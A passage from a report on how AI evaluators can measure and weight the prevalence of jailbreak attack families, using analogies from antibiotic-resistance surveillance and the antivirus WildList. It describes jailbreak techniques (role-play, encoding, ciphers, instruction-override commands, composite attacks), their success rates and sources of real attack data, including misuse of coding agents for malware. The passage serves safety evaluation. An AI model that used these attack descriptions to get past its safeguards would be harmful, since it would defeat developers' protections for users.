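A combination of drugs is harder to judge. In 2015, Europe's guideline recommended ceftriaxone together with azithromycin. *Overall Low Extended-Spectrum Cephalosporin Resistance but high Azithromycin Resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae* found that 7.1% of 2,134 isolates from 24 countries resisted azithromycin, but only one isolate resisted ceftriaxone. Azithromycin resistance had passed the threshold for dropping a drug used alone, but the combination could still have cured more than 95% of patients.

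The 5% threshold is better understood as a convention than as a measured optimum. *Adaptive guidelines for the treatment of gonorrhea*, a modelling study, points to the limited evidence behind it. *Current and future antimicrobial treatment of gonorrhoea* reports that experts have also proposed limits of 1% and 3% for groups in which gonorrhoea spreads quickly, and argues that one threshold may not be the most cost-effective choice everywhere. A low limit reduces failed treatments but uses up the few remaining drugs sooner, so the best number depends on how fast the infection spreads and what the alternatives are.

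Sampling matters as much as the choice of threshold. The rule applies to the point estimate, the single best guess, regardless of its uncertainty. If 5 of 100 isolates are resistant, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, while finding 50 of 1,000 narrows the range to roughly 4% to 6.5%. Bias can distort the estimate more than chance does. In the invented clinic that tested only failed treatments, measured resistance would reach 5% when true resistance was just 0.3%, and the country would abandon a drug that almost always worked.

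An evaluator can also fix a threshold in advance, but can't reuse the 5% figure. A 5% failure rate matters for a drug because the failures leave patients ill, but a jailbreak that fails that often is still a very strong attack.

### Scoring the bacteria that matter most

A single threshold works for gonorrhoea because the decision concerns one infection and one main outcome. WHO has to compare very different infections for its Bacterial Priority Pathogens List, first published in 2017 and updated in 2024. The list is mainly meant to direct research towards the resistant bacteria for which new drugs are most needed.

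Sati, Carrara and colleagues (2025), in *The WHO Bacterial Priority Pathogens List 2024*, describe how WHO made the update. An advisory group of 23 experts first settled on 24 candidates, each a type of bacterium with a particular resistance. The group removed five from the 2017 list and added four. It then rated each candidate on eight criteria:

- the share of infected patients who die
- the number of new cases
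- years lived with disability
- the ten-year trend in resistance
- how easily the bacterium spreads
- how well existing measures prevent it
- how treatable it is
- whether new drugs are likely to arrive soon

Some ratings came directly from data. For mortality, for instance, there were five levels, from under 5% of patients to over 30%. Others, such as preventability, relied partly on expert judgement. A survey then set the weights. Experts answered a series of questions, a median of 43 each, that asked them to choose between two alternatives, and software worked out from their choices how much each criterion mattered to them. Of the 100 experts invited, 79 gave usable answers. The final score has this general form:

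score(b) = Σ_c w_c · v_c(b)

For bacterium b, v_c(b) is its rating on criterion c, scaled from 0 to 1, and w_c is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 100%. Treatability received 21% and mortality 16%, and together with the resistance trend they made up 48%. *Klebsiella pneumoniae* resistant to carbapenems, the class that includes imipenem, scored highest, at 84%, and penicillin-resistant group B streptococci scored lowest, at 28%. Methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) causes a lot of illness, but it scored only 59% because doctors can still treat it with other drugs.

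WHO labelled the top quarter of scores "critical", the middle half "high" and the bottom quarter "medium". These labels are relative, so about a quarter of the candidates would be critical even if all of them became less dangerous.

Sati and colleagues tested whether the ranking depended on who answered the survey. Experts from poorer countries gave less weight to treatability (17%) and more to the number of cases (14%, against 11% overall). The ranking did not change significantly when the team recalculated it by profession, region and national income, or when they left out the least consistent respondents. That is reassuring, since only 63% of the experts answered consistently on both of the questions that were repeated.

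These checks varied the experts, and therefore the weights, but not the scales that turned evidence into ratings. *Prioritisation for future surveillance, prevention and control of 98 communicable diseases*, a Belgian ranking, suggests that the scales matter too. Most alternative sets of weights replaced at most two of the top 20 diseases, but one set replaced six, as did a different way of converting answers into numbers. An evaluator who scores jailbreaks on both prevalence and severity should vary the scales as well as the weights.

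Drug-resistant tuberculosis didn't fit the common scheme because it is a long illness that usually needs at least four drugs for six months or more. WHO therefore assessed it separately at first and only later applied the eight criteria. WHO (2024) acknowledges that its advisers did not unanimously support the second assessment or all of the resulting ratings. Tuberculosis still entered the critical group, based on both assessments. A precise total score can conceal the fact that experts don't fully accept the comparison behind it.

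### Chloroquine's return in Malawi

Laboratories can keep testing a drug after a treatment guideline drops it. GLASS still collects results for ciprofloxacin against gonorrhoea, for example. The history of the malaria drug chloroquine is a strong argument for continuing such tests.

In 1993 Malawi became the first country in sub-Saharan Africa to stop treating ordinary malaria with chloroquine, switching to sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine. Chloroquine had been failing in up to 57.8% of cases, according to the review *Azithromycin plus chloroquine*. The share of parasites carrying a genetic marker of chloroquine resistance fell from 85% in 1992 to 13% in 2000, as *Chloroquine sensitivity* reports, and researchers who sampled parasites in 2001 found none with the marker. In 2005, chloroquine successfully treated 79 of 80 children with malaria.

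The resistant parasites probably declined because the mutation that protects them from chloroquine makes them less fit in its absence. Genetic evidence suggests that susceptible parasites had survived unnoticed in people without symptoms, then spread again once chloroquine use fell. Defences against jailbreaks could fade similarly if developers stopped training against an attack that no longer seemed to matter.

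Laufer, Thesing and colleagues (2012), in *A Longitudinal Trial Comparing Chloroquine as Monotherapy or in Combination*, report that chloroquine-susceptible malaria was still predominant in Malawi more than a decade after the drug was withdrawn. They were studying how to reintroduce chloroquine for limited uses, and whether a partner drug could stop resistance from returning. Mwanza, Joshi and colleagues (2016), in *The return of chloroquine-susceptible Plasmodium falciparum malaria in Zambia*, note that resistance also declined in many other countries that stopped using the drug.

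How completely a country stops using the drug seems to matter. Malawi backed its withdrawal of chloroquine with an intensive public campaign, although *Azithromycin-chloroquine and the intermittent preventive treatment of malaria in pregnancy* points out that private sellers still offered it. The two accounts are compatible if most people stopped buying the drug.

Papua New Guinea dropped chloroquine in 2010, but *Lack of significant recovery of chloroquine sensitivity in Plasmodium falciparum parasites* found that the dose needed to inhibit parasites in the laboratory had not changed significantly between 2002–2003 and 2016–2018. The one early sign of recovery was that the share of parasites with the susceptible form of the gene rose from 2.3% to 11.7% between 2016 and 2018. In Malawi, by contrast, 28 of 29 isolates had responded to chloroquine within five years of its withdrawal. Health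 agencies therefore have to keep testing a retired drug to learn whether it works again, because the time since its retirement is a poor guide.

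## What counts as one attack family

An evaluator has to decide where one attack family ends and the next begins before measuring how common a family is, weighting it or retiring it. This is difficult because attackers often combine techniques. Suppose an evaluator has records of 100 real jailbreak attempts. Forty use only role-play, 20 use only encoding, and 40 place an encoded request inside a role-play.

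| How the evaluator treats the 40 combined attempts | Role-play | Encoding | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as role-play | 80% | 20% | – |
| Counts them as encoding | 40% | 60% | – |
| Leaves them out | 67% | 33% | – |
| Gives them their own family | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Counts them under both techniques | 80% | 60% | – |

The prevalence of encoding ranges from 20% to 60%, even though the attempts are the same. The last row adds up to 140%, so its figures can't serve as the weights w_t(f), which must sum to one.

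The split also affects a score that weights every family equally. If role-play succeeds 30% of the time and encoding 10%, the average is 20%. If the evaluator divides role-play into three families that each succeed 30% of the time, the average rises to 25% even though the model hasn't changed.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compared 44 published schemes for classifying jailbreaks and prompt injections (texts that override the instructions of an application built on a model). No two schemes divided the techniques in the same way, and one listed 29 while another listed five.

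### How MLCommons built its taxonomy

In February 2026, MLCommons published a taxonomy of single-message jailbreaks. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe its construction in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They wanted different organisations to label the same attack the same way, and each label to keep its meaning across benchmark releases.

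The team searched Google Scholar, IEEE Xplore and other academic databases for work that first appeared between 2015 and 2025. They also checked code repositories and online lists, because several important jailbreaks had circulated among practitioners before reaching academic databases. After removing duplicates, they screened titles and abstracts and read the remaining papers in full. A source had to be in English and describe an attack in enough detail to classify it. The team excluded attacks that needed several turns or did not carry over to modern models. Under a separate rule, they included attacks that had drawn major press coverage, spread quickly among practitioners or interested standards bodies.

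The taxonomy groups attacks only by how the attacker manipulates the prompt. Type of harm is not a criterion, because the same role-play can carry a request about a weapon or a fraud. A developer could not tell from a success rate for "weapons" which technique got through.

The team drafted a tree of categories from existing knowledge, placed the collected attacks in it, and revised it wherever an attack fitted two branches or none. Each attack had to go to exactly one leaf, the most specific level of the tree, according to its dominant mechanism. They stopped revising once a full pass through the attacks met five conditions:

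- The tree needed no new branch.
- No branch needed splitting or merging.
- No two branches described the same mechanism.
- Every leaf and major branch had at least one real attack as an example.
- Every collected attack fitted exactly one leaf.

They also required the tree to be small and clear enough for practitioners to use, which is a matter of judgement.

The result has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves, and Maple and colleagues kept it unchanged for the October benchmark. MLCommons uses "family" only for the top level:

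- **Perturbation** changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
- **Encoding abuse** changes how the request is represented, for example by putting it in a cipher or a data format.
- **Overt carriers** use open devices such as role-play or a command to ignore the rules.
- **Composition and ordering** relies on how the parts of the prompt are arranged.

Adding a leaf for a new kind of attack doesn't require moving older attacks, which helps keep old results comparable. The taxonomy's prevalence figures are shares of the evidence the team collected, not of real attempts, so an evaluator who used them as w_t(f) would be weighting attacks by how often people had documented them.

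Papers that sort attacks by mechanism can still arrive at different families. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) has seven: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. MLCommons excludes data poisoning because it happens during training. Papers also differ on the meaningless strings that optimisation software produces to defeat a model's safeguards. MLCommons puts them under perturbation, while Damianakis and Psounis, in *SoK*, usually class them as obfuscation.

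### Attacks built from parts

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published a scheme in July 2026 that treats combination as normal. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a single basic technique a primitive and a combination of two or more a composite. Fixing every detail of an attack, such as its wording and format, gives a variant, which is what they actually run and score. Their 67 basic techniques have four roles:

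- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request and can work as attacks on their own.
- 21 augmentations support the attack, for example with a persona or a false claim of authority.
- 17 transforms change the form of the content, for example by encoding it or turning text into an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply.

The combinations multiply quickly. Each augmentation can be present or absent, which gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible sets. An attack also has one of 23 core strategies, at most one transform (18 options, including none) and at most one follow-up (seven options):

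23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6.1 billion

Many of these combinations are invalid, but Timm and colleagues still count more than 100 million variants, far more than they could test. Variants are also too specific for measuring prevalence, since two attackers would rarely use the same one. Basic techniques are more practical because an evaluator can record which ones appear in each attempt.

For the encoded role-play in the opening example, an evaluator using FAR.AI's scheme records role-play as the core strategy and encoding as a transform. Under MLCommons's scheme, someone has to decide which technique dominates, and if they choose role-play, the encoding isn't recorded. If a developer then improves the detection of encoded text, this attack may stop working, and the measured success of role-play would fall even though ordinary role-play works as well as before.

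The MLCommons taxonomy doesn't cover attacks that combine two techniques if neither clearly dominates. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues leave such prompts for a later version. Excluding them makes it easier to meet the condition that every attack fits one leaf, so meeting it is weaker evidence that the taxonomy is complete than it first appears.

Combined attacks seem too common to ignore. Damianakis and Psounis sorted 4,663 prompt-injection templates from 13 benchmarks into six classes, allowing more than one class per template. Only 38.3% of templates belonged to a single class, and the average was about 1.9 classes. The median template used three techniques. In a sample of 4,000 templates from a competition in which people attacked a live defence, the average was about 3.3 classes. Most entries in that competition failed, and prompt injections may be more mixed than jailbreaks, so these averages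 may not hold for successful jailbreaks. Even so, a scheme that doesn't allow for combinations could work worst on attacks from people who are adapting to a defence.

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues reasonably justify their rule by arguing that annotators are more likely to disagree when categories overlap. But labelling can still be consistent even with overlap. Damianakis and Psounis compared a language model's labels for 300 templates with those of the first author, who had not seen the model's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of labels scored 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. People who did not help design the scheme might agree less often.

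Another solution is to put combined attacks in a separate category, as *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *JailBound* (2026) do. Each attack then keeps a single label, but the combined category can include attacks that have no technique in common.

FAR.AI avoids a sharp boundary when it estimates how many distinct jailbreaks it has found. For each pair of attacks, it calculates:

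overlap = techniques found in both attacks ÷ techniques found in either attack

The calculation first drops any technique that every attack in the pool uses. Suppose only two attacks in a large pool work, and they work equally well. Each uses three techniques, two of which they share. Their overlap is the two shared techniques divided by the four distinct techniques they use in total, or 0.5, so FAR.AI's formula counts them as about 1.3 distinct jailbreaks instead of two.

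### Grouping attacks by effect

An evaluator could instead group attacks by their effects on models, putting two attacks in the same family if both work against the same models or if a defence trained on one also stops the other. Influenza researchers similarly use antigenic distance to group strains by how antibodies respond to them.

These invented success rates show how the groups might differ from a taxonomy based on mechanism:

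| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First role-play | 40% | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| Encoding | 38% | 12% | 27% | 7% |
| Second role-play | 6% | 30% | 9% | 41% |

The first role-play belongs with encoding when attacks are grouped by effect, because their success rates rise and fall together across the four models. The second role-play follows nearly the opposite pattern, although a taxonomy would put the two role-plays together. An evaluator with room for only two attacks should therefore keep the second role-play and either the first role-play or encoding.

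A weak model may be vulnerable to almost every attack, which makes unrelated attacks look alike. Subtracting each model's average attack success rate before comparing attacks would reduce this problem.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. It measured how much each of 11 attacks raised biology test scores in 65 versions of models trained to forget hazardous biology. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in success, so the 11 attacks were far from independent. However, some of the attacks altered the model itself, which an ordinary user of a hosted chatbot can't do, and the study tested the recovery of forgotten knowledge, which differs from getting past a refusal.

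Similar methods can also show when a test's name is misleading. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that three abilities explained 77% of the variation in 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. HarmBench and AdvBench, both sets of harmful requests, fell under different abilities, although the two abilities were moderately correlated.

Effect groups depend on which models and kinds of harm the evaluator tests. Across 20 open-weight models, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that jailbreaks transferred better between models that represented inputs in similar ways, and that no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Testing ten closely related models may therefore provide little more evidence than testing one about whether two attacks belong in the same group. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised success rates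 across models and kinds of harm, while others helped only in some cases.

Studies of defences give conflicting answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raised the question of whether resistance to one category of attack improves resistance to others. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to recognise successful jailbreaks. When the researchers left one of the ten attacks out of training, the probes' average accuracy on that attack was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. By that test, the attacks look like many separate groups.

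*AttentionSwitch* (2026) found nearly the reverse with a defence for language models. A version trained only on harmful requests without jailbreaks rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. A version trained only on handwritten jailbreaks rejected 98.3%, and one trained only on machine-optimised jailbreaks rejected 97.2%. By that test, all the attacks belong to one group. The defence probably responds to the harmful request, which stays the same when the attack changes. An evaluator who kept only one attack because of this result would learn little about models without such a defence.

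Neither comparing models' internal activity nor comparing the text of attacks can reliably replace running every attack on many models, though both would be cheaper. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that jailbreaks of the same type produced similar internal activity, but warned that this doesn't necessarily mean they work the same way. Damianakis and Psounis used software to cluster attack texts. Two templates with the same techniques shared a cluster 98% of the time when they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time when they came from different ones, largely because each benchmark has its own style of wording.

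### Choosing a unit for each purpose

| Unit | Best suited to | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf per attack | Stating what a benchmark covers and comparing results over several years | The other techniques in a combined attack |
| Every basic technique in an attack | Recording attacks found in use and building new combinations to test | Shares that add up to 100%, and a success rate that doesn't depend on the other techniques present |
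| Effect group | Finding tests that duplicate one another and choosing one to represent the rest | Stable groups, since new models and defences can change them, and a place for a new attack before anyone has tested it |

The most useful record of an attempt is a list of the basic techniques it uses. An evaluator can use a fixed rule to turn that list into a single label, but can't recover the list from the label. If the labelling rule changes, the evaluator can apply the new rule to the old records and recalculate past prevalence. WHO wants national centres to receive every drug-resistance result for a similar reason.

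For the weights, the evaluator can treat common combinations as separate families. Role-play alone, encoding alone and encoded role-play would each have a share, and rare combinations would go under "other", so the total would still be 100%. The number of families should stay manageable because Damianakis and Psounis found that only a few pairs of classes occur together often. The evaluator would have to decide in advance how common a combination must be to get its own family, because a later change in that threshold could look like a change in what attackers do.

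## Finding out which attacks are in real use

Evaluators need records of real attempts to calculate an attack family's prevalence, but nobody has a complete set. Evaluators can draw on seven partial sources. The delays below are rough judgements.

| Source | Whom it observes | What it misses | Typical delay | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's traffic | Users of that developer's hosted models | Attacks its detectors don't flag, and people who run open-weight models themselves | Hours inside the company, months in public reports | The developer, while others get summaries |
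| Production guardrail | Users of the businesses that installed it | Everyone else, and attacks too rare to form a pattern | Hours to weeks | The vendor and its customers |
| Bug bounty | People who attack for a reward | Attackers who would rather keep a working jailbreak | Days to weeks | The company running the bounty |
| Public contest | Volunteers working on set tasks | Goals and methods outside the rules | Months | Anyone, if the organisers release the data |
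| Forum | People who share jailbreaks | People who don't, and how often anyone uses a prompt | Hours to days | Anyone, except on closed channels |
| Incident report | Attackers whose harm someone noticed and traced to AI | Failed attempts and unnoticed successes | Weeks to years | Anyone, usually without the prompt |
| Research paper | Researchers | Whether anyone else uses the attack | Months | Anyone |

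### Developers' traffic and misuse reports

Piet and colleagues consider user traffic the most accurate basis for measuring how jailbreaks change, but privacy restrictions keep it from outside researchers, so they had to simulate part of their data. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) does study real conversations, but it examines what it takes for a person to develop a jailbreak rather than how common each jailbreak family is.

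Even a developer first has to find the jailbreaks among ordinary conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. Detectors trained on known jailbreaks can miss unfamiliar ones, so Piet and colleagues supplemented theirs with a method that tests for a jailbreak's effect. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, attaches it to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. The method caught some machine-generated attacks that the trained detector had missed.

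The method missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. The 1% matters because most traffic is harmless. In a hypothetical sample of a million conversations with 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the method would catch 959 of them and raise almost 10,000 false alarms. Staff would have to review the flagged conversations before using them to calculate prevalence.

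Sorting attempts into families is even harder. Giarrusso and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the user's side of 91 dialogues that contained successful jailbreaks. It classified 65.9% of them as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% when it was also given the researchers' taxonomy. Even with the taxonomy, it identified on average only 26% of the correct technique labels at the broadest level. Damianakis and Psounis found near-perfect agreement between a model and a person, but on attack templates rather than whole dialogues. Newer models may do better than GPT-5, but a developer should still check a sample of automatic labels by hand before trusting the resulting estimates of each family's share.

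Public misuse reports are useful because they describe actual attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample leaves out attackers who revealed little. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques.

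ATT&CK classifies what attackers did with Claude's help, not how they got Claude to help. For example, 64.7% of the accounts used AI for a technique called "Obfuscated Files or Information", which means hiding malicious software from security programs. Despite its name, the technique is not an encoding jailbreak, so the 64.7% figure is no basis for weighting encoding attacks in an evaluation.

The results are more useful for choosing seed prompts and test settings. About 69% of the accounts sought help building tools such as malware, while only 6.5% sought help moving through a network they had already entered. About 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an evaluation run only in a chat window would miss the setting where most of these attackers worked.

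Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Surveillance of antibiotic resistance has the same problem, because a change in who gets tested can look like a change in the bacteria.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the oldest cases were about nine months old at publication. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so counting techniques across them would overstate how common unusual attacks are. In one case, an attacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks, which could make the attacker's traffic look like a legitimate customer's.

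### A production guardrail

A guardrail is a separate model that screens what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. A company that sells one can observe attacks on many businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, used live traffic to keep its guardrail current. Sangfor deployed the first version on 30 March 2026 and had found 15 new threats by June. The study, published in August, covers six of them, each of which led to one update.

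Only three of the six were jailbreak techniques: rewriting a request in classical Chinese, role-play, and disguising a request in mathematical symbols. The other three were harmful subjects that the guardrail had not learned to recognise, such as help with gambling.

The system could find new subjects automatically. It measured how far each conversation was in meaning from the ten most similar training examples, and kept those that were farther away than 99% of the training examples were from one another. It then grouped similar conversations. Groups of at least 30 went to staff, who decided whether each was a new kind of harm, a harmless change in how people used the chatbot, or noise.

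Ming and colleagues considered automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques too unreliable, so Sangfor staff collected them from customer feedback, internal testing, recent papers and security forums. They gathered at least 30 examples of each technique. Ming and colleagues state that every update responded to a threat that had got past the guardrail in live traffic. But staff may have first read about some of the techniques on forums or elsewhere, so Sangfor's list and a forum are not independent sources.

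A family can also appear on such a list because a guardrail was blocking too many harmless prompts. Role-play is one of the oldest kinds of jailbreak, and Sangfor's original guardrail already caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play prompts in the test set. Its main fault was blocking 66.9% of the harmless ones. The role-play update cut wrongful blocking to 1.7% and left the detection rate almost unchanged, at 97.7%. An evaluator who knew only that Sangfor had updated its guardrail against role-play might wrongly conclude that many new role-play attacks were getting through.

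Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. These figures don't include the time between an attack's first use and its discovery. Before the system existed, Sangfor's team could take on only three or four new threats a month, so a low count from that period might reflect the team's capacity rather than the number of new attacks.

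After failing twice to learn one of the 15 threats, an attack in a language with little training data, the system passed it to staff. It also can't yet handle long conversations, because Sangfor's customers mostly send single messages. Outside evaluators can measure how well an attack works with the nine test sets that Sangfor released, six of which come mainly from live traffic. But they can't use a test set built around one technique to find out how common that technique is.

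### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Its participants may be highly skilled and often attack the safeguards that real users face. However, bounties usually pay only the first person to report a weakness, so people have little reason to send the repeat reports that would show an attack is common.

A collection of jailbreaks drawn partly from a bounty does not necessarily show how common each technique is. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty, government testers in Britain and the United States, and published papers. Nineteen of them (68%) use ciphers, but the researchers chose the 28 to cover a broad range of realistic techniques, so that percentage does not show how common ciphers were among the attacks people submitted.

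The way a bounty scores submissions can also influence what people look for. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* gives the formula that 0DIN, a bug bounty for AI systems, uses to rate a jailbreak:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × quality)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and harmful subjects on which the jailbreak works. The last term is the average quality of the harmful replies. For bounty submissions, 0DIN counts at most five vendors and ten models.

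The formula has no term for how often anyone uses the jailbreak. A jailbreak that works everywhere scores 10 even if only its discoverer has ever tried it, while one that thousands of people use against a single popular model scores at most 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.30 + 0.30), or 6.65. If payments rise with the score, participants have a reason to search for general jailbreaks, whether or not attackers use them.

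### What students tried in a contest

Contest organisers can record failed attempts as well as successes, so they can measure how common each family of attacks is and how often it works. Giarrusso and colleagues did this with 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, and they wrote mostly in Italian. The nine tasks included drawing out biased or dangerous content, obtaining private information and making the model reveal a hidden word.

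The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 dialogues by hand, and 185 of them (13.6%) contained a successful attack. Many dialogues combined several attack families, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Family | Share of dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 18.3% | 14.4% |
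| Data poisoning | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| No technique | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Ready-made automatic attacks | 3.7% | 23.5% |

"Data poisoning" here means planting false or harmful material during the conversation, often step by step, and doesn't involve the model's training data.

The most common family wasn't the most successful, so neither column can substitute for the other. But the success rates are too close together to rank the families reliably. Even the widest gap among the seven families, between data poisoning (34 of 198) and encoding (13 of 139), is only slightly larger than chance might produce, and the dialogues aren't independent because many came from the same students.

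The rules and tasks also affected the results. Students could reuse published automatic attacks but could not run software to create new ones, so the 3.7% is weak evidence of what a well-equipped attacker would choose. Only 91 of the 185 successes remained when the researchers set aside the tasks about hidden words, hidden instructions and arbitrary restrictions, whose goals differ from the harmful requests in a typical jailbreak evaluation. On one of those tasks, getting around an arbitrary restriction, students succeeded 48% of the time.

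The contest is better evidence of what people with some technical training try first. Thirty-six of the 48 students presented a request as part of a harmless activity, such as research. Counting students instead of dialogues keeps one persistent person from dominating the figures, much as WHO counts each patient once.

Encoding and obfuscation appeared in 10.2% of these dialogues, compared with 68% for ciphers in the collection of 28 jailbreaks. The categories don't match exactly, but the large gap suggests that the mix of attacks depends heavily on who is attacking, what they are attacking and how the examples were selected. A larger contest would reduce chance error but wouldn't remove this dependence. HackAPrompt collected about 600,000 prompts, but its entrants were still competitors working to set rules.

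### Forums, incident reports and papers

Forums can give an early public sign of a new attack. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier work that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Anyone can read many of these, but a post or a vote doesn't show that someone tried the attack. On JailbreakChat, the sharing site that Piet and colleagues used, registered users voted prompts up or down, and the page listed the highest-scoring ones first. This made popular prompts the easiest to find, which could have helped them stay at the top. The site stopped being maintained in 2024, so an evaluator who relied on it alone would have lost their only data source.

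Incident reports cover only harm that someone has noticed. Unlike forum posts, they can confirm that an attacker achieved something. But a fraud victim may never learn that AI was involved. Investigators may not recover the prompt, and if they do, they have good reason not to publish it. Incident reports are therefore more useful for judging how serious a kind of misuse is than for measuring how common a jailbreak family is.

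Research papers usually describe attacks in enough detail to reproduce them. But researchers may publish an attack because it is new, easy to automate or very successful in a laboratory, regardless of how popular it is among criminals.

The prevalence figures in the MLCommons taxonomy have the same limitation, because Maple and colleagues counted attacks in their collected evidence, not attempts by attackers. When choosing that evidence, they prioritised attacks with a clear threat model, reusable code or data, or measured results. These criteria are sensible for a taxonomy, but they favour attacks that researchers have studied well. A technique that 30 papers examine but nobody uses would look far more prevalent than a prompt that 10,000 people copy from one forum post.

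A literature search can also miss an attack that has only just become known, so MLCommons has a separate rule for prominent attacks. Maple and colleagues admit an attack under this rule if their security group agrees that it has had substantial coverage in the press or incident reports, that practitioners have taken it up rapidly, or that outside bodies are interested in using it for benchmarks or standards.

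The group records these attacks separately from those found in the literature search, so readers can still tell which attacks were in the original sample. The rule is quick to apply because one signal is enough, but it sets no numerical threshold, so two groups could reasonably disagree about what counts as "substantial". It also largely measures attention, which means a jailbreak that makes headlines can qualify without confirmed use in a real attack, and one that criminals use quietly may never qualify.

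### How antivirus testers built the WildList

In the early 1990s, antivirus testers had to separate known threats from threats in use. Researchers had collected thousands of viruses, but many existed only in those collections. A product could earn a high score by detecting viruses its customers would never encounter.

In 1993, the antivirus researcher Joe Wells started the WildList, a list of viruses found infecting real users' computers. Volunteers, many of whom worked for antivirus companies, reported the viruses they found. A virus entered the main list only after at least two volunteers had reported it. Viruses with one reporter went on a supplementary list, so early sightings were not lost. The magazine Virus Bulletin and other testers then expected every product to detect at least the viruses on the main list.

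Requiring two reporters reduced the influence of mistakes and isolated cases, but it also added delay. By the time a tester used the list, antivirus companies had often had weeks or months to add its viruses to their products, and good products came to detect nearly all of them. For many years the list also mostly covered programs that copy themselves, while criminals increasingly used ones that don't. Some attackers began sending each victim a slightly different file, so two reporters might never see the same one. The list also didn't show how many computers each virus had infected.

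Testers therefore began using prevalence data, which security products can collect automatically from customers' computers. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an association of security companies and testers, set up the Real-Time Threat List, through which companies share recent samples and report where and how often they have seen them. Testers can then focus on current, widespread threats. The data still cover only threats that the participating companies' products detect on computers running them.

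Evaluators could adopt a similar rule for jailbreaks. A family would enter the main list once two developers had each confirmed it in their own traffic, and those with one confirmation would go on a watch list. The rule should apply to families rather than exact prompts, because attackers can reword a prompt even more easily than they can alter a file. Once developers agreed on how to label the families, they could also report monthly counts for each one without sharing conversations, which would reduce the privacy problem and give evaluators the prevalence figures that the WildList lacked.

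### Estimating what nobody has seen

Even good records leave out some attacks. Two statistical methods can estimate how much is missing, although both depend on assumptions that jailbreak data can easily violate. The numbers in this part are invented for illustration.

The first method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

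chance that the next record comes from an unseen family ≈ families seen exactly once ÷ all records

Suppose a developer logs 1,000 jailbreaks, and 40 of them are the only one of their family. The estimate is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. If the developer picked one record at random and compared it with the other 999, it would look like a new family 4% of the time, because only those 40 records have no other member of their family in the log.

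Estimating the share of attempts that use unseen attack families helps an evaluator judge how far a score could be wrong. Suppose the known families, weighted correctly, succeed 10% of the time, and unseen families make up 4% of attempts. If the unseen attacks never work, the overall success rate is 0.96 × 10%, or 9.6%. If they always work, it is 13.6%. The estimate doesn't show how many unseen families there are, since the 4% could come from one family or a hundred rare ones.

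Repeated attempts by the same attacker can make the estimate too low. If every attacker in the log tried each jailbreak twice, no family would have exactly one record and the estimate would fall to zero, even though just as many families would still be missing. The developer should count each family once per attacker, as far as it can tell attackers apart. Dividing attacks into narrower families raises the estimate, because it creates more families with only one record.

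The estimate also assumes that the next record comes from the same mix of attacks as the log, which becomes less likely as attackers change their methods. It covers only attacks that the developer's detectors can flag, so any family they never flag is missing from both the log and the 4%.

The second method, capture–recapture, comes from the study of wild animals. Biologists mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a new catch has marks. An evaluator can do the same with two lists of attack families:

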